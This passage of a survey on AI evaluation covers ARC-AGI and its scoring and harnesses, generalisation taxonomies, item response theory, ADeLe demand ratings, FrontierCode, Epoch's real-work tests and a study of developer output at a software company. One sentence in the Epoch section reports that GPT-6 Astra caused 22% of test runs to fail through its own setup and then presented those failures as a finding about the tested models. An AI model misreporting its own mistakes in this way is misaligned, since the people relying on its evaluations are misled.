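This could happen because the writers respond only to the latest model's errors, while the next model has to handle all the data so far. Suppose that questions of kinds A and B each make up 5% of ordinary questions, and that models of a certain design can learn to answer either kind but not both.

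1. The first model fails on both kinds, so it is right 90% of the time. The writers mostly find questions of kind A.
2. The second model trains on those questions, learns kind A and is right 95% of the time. The writers now find questions of kind B.
3. The third model trains on both collections. It learns kind B at the cost of kind A, and stays at 95%.

The writers can defeat every later model too, so the process looks productive, but accuracy on ordinary questions never rises above 95%.

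Shirali and colleagues also studied a design in which the rounds form a hierarchy instead of a single sequence. It guarantees strictly more progress but is much more complex. Their theorem shows that progress can stall, not that it typically does. In the example, adding more rounds would not end the stall, but a new kind of model that could handle both A and B would end it at once.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

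All three methods record how many questions a model gets right. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such a score measures skill, which developers can buy with enough training data or by building in human knowledge. He proposed to measure instead how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

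*Priors* are what the system knows before it meets a task, and *experience* is the practice it gets on that task. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the test situations differ from that practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. An ordinary benchmark gives them the same score, but Chollet's measure rates the first much higher. A third system may need no practice because a programmer wrote the winning strategy into it. Its priors are very large, and the credit for its skill belongs to the programmer.

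Chollet defined these quantities through the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) only approximates the idea. Each task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells square. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic knowledge, including simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each task has its own rule, and the small number of examples limits how much experience the test-taker can get with it.

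This design controls what a test-taker sees during the test, but not what it practised on beforehand. A model trained on millions of grid puzzles starts with much more prior knowledge than a person who has never seen one, and the score does not adjust for that difference.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for five years. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through huge numbers of possible programs, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's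 spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation.

This history supports Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. The best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, almost doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly changed. Solving the puzzles evidently required something that models gained from reasoning at length but not from greater size or more training text.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but used rules that take more steps to work out, so people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. At least two members of the public solved each task. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and that the reasoning models then available scored in single digits. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models in that list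 have the same score, 98.5%.

Entrants in ARC Prize's competition made similar progress on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The best score in 2025 was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% the following year and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize itself doubts that all this progress came from better learning. A computer can check the answer to a grid puzzle, so developers can automate practice. A model generates new puzzles and tries to solve them, and the developers then train it on the reasoning behind the correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, few hidden tasks will be very different from anything in training.

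The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence that practice inflated the score, since a model could learn the colour code from a few public examples.

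### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers also hid a larger share of the material. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every hidden one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. They deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. To check that two games differed, they tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

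The score compares an agent's actions with those of people seeing the game for the first time, so it measures experience more directly than the earlier versions did. Let $a_l$ be the number of actions the agent needs to complete level $l$, and $h_l$ the human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who completed that level. The level's score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

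and is zero if the agent doesn't finish. (The paper's printed formula squares the cap as well, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first $k$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+\dots+k}{15},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{5} l\,S_l}{15}\right)$$

The first term prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The total is the average over all games.

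Squaring the ratio means that extra actions lower the score sharply. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and completes no others scores 40%. Matching the baseline on only the first level of every game would give 6.7%. The best model scored 0.50% at launch, so leading models rarely completed even the introductory levels efficiently.

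ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared these results with a human score of 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the designers included only games that at least two of them completed. The 100% therefore means that every game can be completed by some people, not that a typical person would complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

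On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November. Leading models took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and about five months on ARC-AGI-3.

The results also contradicted one of ARC Prize's predictions, that people would remain more efficient even when models could complete the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

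Since the games were hidden, this is strong evidence that Astra can learn new games of this kind. It doesn't show how much Astra practised on similar games in training, which outsiders can't check. ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. However, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. Until ARC Prize settles which is right, a gap between the two scores is difficult to interpret.

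ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call the model artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### The software around the model

A language model plays a game through software called a *harness*, which shows it the grid, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies.

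OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

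OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests confirmed that memory affects scores a great deal. ARC Prize now also reports results with a second harness that uses each provider's own memory features. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with later ones from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
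| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the provider's features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% mixes two different tests. The rise with the standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

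The choice of harness may also affect the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness, at 81.2%. In ARC Prize's general results list, which doesn't label the harness, it scores 97.7% but ranks behind GPT-6.2.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between providers, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. That is reasonable for comparing models, but less so for comparing models with people, who could remember their own thoughts between moves. Chollet has accepted part of the objection and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

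He excludes custom harnesses because people can put their own solutions into them. A harness built by a Duke University team around Claude Opus 4.6 raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. ARC Prize has not verified that score, which covers only the public games. The team also used another model to rerun games that had gone badly, and kept the higher result.

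Others might object that models receive the grid as text while people see a picture. ARC Prize replies that this format can't be what limits models, because the Duke harness succeeded with it. But that success was in one game, which is weak evidence for the general claim, because the format could still have made other games harder for the models of early 2026. The near-perfect scores since September show that the format is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models.

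### Do intelligence tests predict practical performance?

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach, arguing that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it fail to predict how well models do practical work. They compare ARC-AGI scores with votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and with results on question answering, information extraction and programming. The models that do best on ARC-AGI often don't do best on the other measures.

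That comparison is weaker for ARC-AGI-2 than for ARC-AGI-1. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, models scored between 0% and 9% on it, and scores so close together can't predict much. Votes on LMArena are also an imperfect standard, because they partly reflect which style of answer visitors like.

Dhar and colleagues would evaluate *generality* instead, which they define as a model's average performance over the tasks in its environment:

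$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, and $Q$ is the distribution of tasks. This definition requires neither a hidden quality called intelligence nor a fixed list of important tasks. They add that an average is not enough, since two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other only on trivial ones. So they also measure how widely a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty, and consider a model with a smaller spread more general.

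The second measure can't be used alone, because by their formula a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The problem with the average is that somebody has to choose $Q$. If $Q$ contains only familiar kinds of task, developers can raise the average through practice, and it will reveal little about how a model performs on something new. If $Q$ includes unfamiliar tasks, somebody has to keep producing them, as ARC Prize does.

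In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that its games require models to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, just as real tasks do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that rising scores on the earlier versions signalled the arrival of useful coding agents. Scores on many other benchmarks rose over the same period, so this is weak evidence that ARC-AGI has special predictive value. This evidence is also about progress over time, whereas Dhar and colleagues ask which of several current models will do better at a particular job. The games are now little help in choosing between leading models, because several score above 97% when they can use their providers' memory features.

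## Can evaluations predict performance on new tasks and real work?

People who consult a benchmark usually want to know something it did not test, such as whether a model will answer a particular question or do a particular job. Researchers can predict individual answers better than a total score allows by taking into account what each question demands. Predicting useful work is much harder. In November 2026 the two models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

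### Naming the difference between old and new data

A test of generalisation supports a prediction only about the kind of change it includes. Language researchers often reported that a model "generalised" without saying what had changed. To make this explicit, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the GenBench taxonomy, which describes each experiment on five axes. The table applies these axes to the experiment by Miller, Krauth and colleagues in which models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions answered new questions about Amazon reviews.

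| Axis | Options | Amazon experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use, comparison with human cognition, understanding the model or task, fairness | Practical use |
| Type of generalisation | To new combinations of known parts, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains, or robustness to misleading patterns | New domain |
| Type of shift | In the inputs, in how inputs relate to answers, in both, or merely assumed | Inputs |
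| Source of shift | Natural differences, a deliberate split of natural data, or partly or wholly generated data | Natural differences |
| Locus of shift | Between training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and a later stage, or several of these | Fine-tuning and test |

The type of shift depends on whether $p(x)$ (how common each input is), $p(y\mid x)$ (how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input), or both change. The reviews changed $p(x)$, because their language is unlike Wikipedia's. $p(y\mid x)$ stayed roughly the same, because the right answer to a given question about a given passage did not change. If the researchers had also asked for full sentences instead of short phrases, $p(y\mid x)$ would have changed, and a model that understood every review could still have failed.

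Hupkes and colleagues used the axes to classify more than 400 papers. Practical motives were the most common, and very few experiments were about fairness. Most experiments examined a shift between the test data and the data used for training or fine-tuning, while few examined shifts that began in pretraining or affected several stages at once. This gap has become more serious because leading models get much of their knowledge from pretraining text that developers keep private. Outsiders knew that the problems in GSM1k, the rebuilt test of school arithmetic, were new, but not how much they differed from each model's training data.

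The taxonomy makes no predictions of its own and depends on existing datasets for its experiments. Developers can't compete on it directly, but they can make its labels out of date. Once a developer adds product reviews to a model's training data, the Amazon questions no longer test that model on a new domain.

### Generalising too little and too much

Cognitive scientists ask a different question, which is whether a system will treat new cases as people expect. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish three meanings of "generalisation":

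- As a *process*, it is how a learner gets from examples to something general, or adapts general knowledge to a new setting. A child who has seen several cups may form a concept of a cup (abstraction), apply it to one without a handle (extension), or see that a hollowed hand can serve the same purpose (analogy).
- As a *product*, it is the resulting concept, rule or model.
- As an *operator*, it is the application of that product to new cases.

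A benchmark score measures generalisation only as an operator, meaning how well a system applies what it has learned to new data. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people tend to form sparse concepts that they can recombine, whereas statistical learning produces patterns and probability distributions. Two systems that have learned different things may answer the same test items correctly and then fail on different new ones.

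Ilievski and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. A system *undergeneralises* if a change that should not matter alters its answer, as when an image classifier fails because the camera moved slightly. It *overgeneralises* if it ignores a difference that does matter and confidently gives a false answer. They count invented facts as overgeneralisation, along with predictions about a person based only on statistics for their demographic group.

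Different changes to a test item can reveal the two failures. Suppose a text states that a shop opens from Monday to Friday, and the question is whether it opens on Tuesday. Rewording the question should leave the answer at "yes", but changing "Tuesday" to "Sunday" should change it to "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets two of these three questions right and looks consistent under rewording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues kept each question's meaning fixed in their rewording tests, so those tests could not have exposed the second failure, in which a model keeps its answer when a change in meaning should alter it.

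A model should memorise some facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but memorising who is president of the United States becomes a liability after an election. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which items should be answered by recall and which by generalisation. They can look for unwanted memorisation by comparing a model's results on older and newer tests. Ilievski and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. Such a comparison is stronger evidence when the tests are matched for difficulty, as they were for GSM1k.

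The paper's contrast between people and machines is partly dated. It presents learning from a few examples as a human strength, but GPT-6 Astra has since learned the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people needed. The distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful because it doesn't depend on who is better overall. However, altered tests still usually start from benchmark items, and developers could generate such alterations in bulk and train on them. Their models would then handle those alterations better, but the test would be weaker evidence of how they handle other alterations.

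### Predicting single answers

A model that scores 70% on a test doesn't have a 70% chance on every question. Item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index applies to whole benchmarks, can also estimate the chance for a single question. The formula has the same form, and gives the probability that test-taker $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

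Here $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. With $a_i = 1$, three items would give these probabilities:

| Item | Difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Evaluators estimate a model's ability from its answers. Suppose a model gets the easy and medium items right and the hard one wrong. The probability of that result is $0.73 \times 0.50 \times 0.88 = 0.32$ at ability 0, 0.47 at ability 1 and 0.42 at ability 2. It is highest at an ability of about 1.24. A model with that ability would have a 44% chance of success on a new item with difficulty 1.5.

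Three answers are far too few for a firm prediction. Within one standard error of the estimated ability, the 44% prediction could be anywhere from 15% to 77%. If the model had answered 100 items of each difficulty and its estimated ability were the same, the range would be about 40% to 47%.

The method has weaknesses as a tool for prediction. It gives each model one number for ability, which hides uneven strengths, as on the Epoch index. Evaluators normally estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, so they can't use the formula on a question that nobody has tried. Any contamination in those answers also affects the estimates. A few leaked items may stand out, because a model that misses easy questions but solves hard ones fits the formula poorly. Practice on the whole type of question raises the estimated ability without causing this poor fit.

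### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", addresses both weaknesses by rating the question itself. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular subject, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high). A question about a child's dose of medicine might rate 3 for medical knowledge, 2 for arithmetic and 0 for knowledge of history. The method works as follows:

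1. A language model applies the rubrics to each question in a large collection of public benchmarks.
2. The evaluator runs the model under study on the collection and records which questions it answers correctly.
3. For each kind of demand, the evaluator finds the level at which the model's success rate falls to about one half. These levels make up its ability profile.
4. The evaluator trains a second program, an *assessor*, to predict success from the ratings.
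5. For a new question, the rubrics supply the ratings and the assessor estimates the chance of a correct answer.

The prediction doesn't require any answers to the new question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings this way to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything. It adds that the ratings can show what a benchmark actually tests. For example, a "reasoning" test has a misleading name if most of its questions rate 1 for reasoning and 4 for specialist knowledge.

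Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Assessors based on the ratings predicted success better than assessors based on the wording of the questions. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that the assessors had not been trained on.

An assessor can outperform another predictor and still be unreliable. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an assessor that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the failures. A good assessor must give lower probabilities of success to the questions the model gets wrong. Its probabilities must also match the results, so that the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions rated at 80%.

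All of ADeLe's evidence about a model comes from the questions and answer keys of ordinary benchmarks. If the model had memorised many demanding questions, its profile would be too high and the predictions for new questions too optimistic. If developers competed on these profiles, they would have an incentive to train on material rated as demanding. The ratings would stay correct, since they describe what a question requires of any solver, but the link between ratings and success would have to be estimated again. Question ratings are also of little use for predicting performance on a job with many steps, where a model has to work out what the questions are.

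### Would anyone accept the work?

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as a success if it passes automatic tests, but in open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The fixes came from AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. If an agent scores 60% and maintainers would reject half of its passing fixes, it produces a fix that could be merged as submitted for about 30% of tasks.

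METR, which evaluates AI systems, does not treat the lower figure as a limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers receive comments and revise their work. A team that reviews an agent's changes could therefore get better results.

FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition launched in June 2026, is designed to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code has become the minimum and that a benchmark should measure this further step. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent in that version receives a real issue and a copy of the project, and works alone. Hidden tests check the result, as does a rubric written by the maintainers, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether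 it follows the project's style and conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it published a comparison in which that model scored highest, at 49.1%. By the benchmark's standard, the model produced acceptable changes about half the time. This score isn't directly comparable with SWE-bench Verified scores, because both the tasks and the grading differ.

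FrontierCode is still a benchmark, so competition could affect it as it affects other benchmarks. Maintainers would benefit from agents trained to write tidy code that follows a project's conventions, but less from agents trained to satisfy this particular rubric, because a maintainer may also reject a change that the project doesn't need.

Epoch AI moved further from ordinary benchmarks by testing six models on its own work. The October study, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without help.

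In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the requirements in Epoch's rubrics. But if an employee had submitted the work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected. Models did better on well-defined work such as data analysis than on work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

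A model can meet 65% of requirements without finishing any tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 93% per requirement it would finish about half the tasks, and at 99% about 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation suggests that finished work may stay rare for a long time as models improve and then quickly become common. For one task, making a basic chart, Fable 5.1's first try was already usually acceptable, so Epoch dropped the task from the study and partly automated the work.

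Dropping solved tasks also lowers the average, though not by much here. If all tasks counted equally, adding one with a score of 100% would raise the 65% to about 68%. The small number of tasks and the single attempts create more uncertainty. A fairer standard would also include employees' first drafts, graded the same way, since people's work often comes back for revision too.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Those two models led the capabilities index at the time, so their lead was poor evidence that they could replace an Epoch employee.

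Results from freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index gives agents paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise came from better supporting software rather than better models. The index gives no partial credit, which is one reason its figures are so much lower than Epoch's.

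Developers competing on tests like these could train their models to suit the judges. Fable 5.1 produced one cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style. A developer could probably fix that by training on Epoch's published charts, but the improvement would be of little use to an employer with a different style.

### Output at a software company

Acceptable work doesn't necessarily increase an organisation's output, because people still have to assign it, check it and put it to use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes).

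| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

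Output rose 2.09-fold, but other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 26 while such colleagues go from 20 to 22, the change linked to AI is $1.30/1.10$, or about 18%. Their preferred model is

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta_1 A_{it}+\beta_2\log(1+U_{i,t-1})+\varepsilon_{it}$$

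where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ covers lasting differences between developers, and $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected everyone in a given month. $A_{it}$ records whether the developer used AI that month, and $U_{i,t-1}$ is the number of AI-written lines they had accumulated by the month before. Starting to use AI went with a rise of about 12%. With the accumulated use typical of April 2026, the total was $e^{0.38}$, or 1.46 times the earlier output.

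The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. A simpler estimate of the average effect was 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

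The study can't show that models with better benchmark scores produced the gain, because even 28 months of detailed records were not enough to separate the effect of better models from that of more practice with the tools. Three leading models came out during the period, each while the company's use of AI was already rising steeply. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

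### Why releases rise less than code

A wider study suggests that much of the extra code doesn't lead to more software reaching users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Writing code is only one stage of making software. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 7.4 weeks, and the team can produce 35% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 67% more. Teams may also put more changes into each release, or write code that they later abandon.

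He and colleagues observed such a bottleneck directly. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to a merge. The company kept up mainly by moving reviews to AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But many defects don't lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is little evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain.

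Field results are also hard to compare. He and colleagues cite experiments in which AI sped up isolated tasks by 21% to 56%, and a study in which experienced open-source developers became 19% slower. The age of the code may explain some of the difference. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with a 44% gain in repositories created since 2022 but only a 12% gain in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers have usually moved on to newer models by the time such studies appear.

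Field studies don't need benchmark questions, but they still need a metric, and people can compete on that too. The company's target gave its developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests. He and colleagues found little sign of this, since the typical pull request grew and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the target was a poor guide to any decline in human review, because a merged change counted the same whether or not a person had read it. If AI companies competed on merged changes, they could train agents to propose many small, safe ones. Downloads would be harder to inflate that way, but they are a weaker measure of the model because they also depend on price, marketing and luck.
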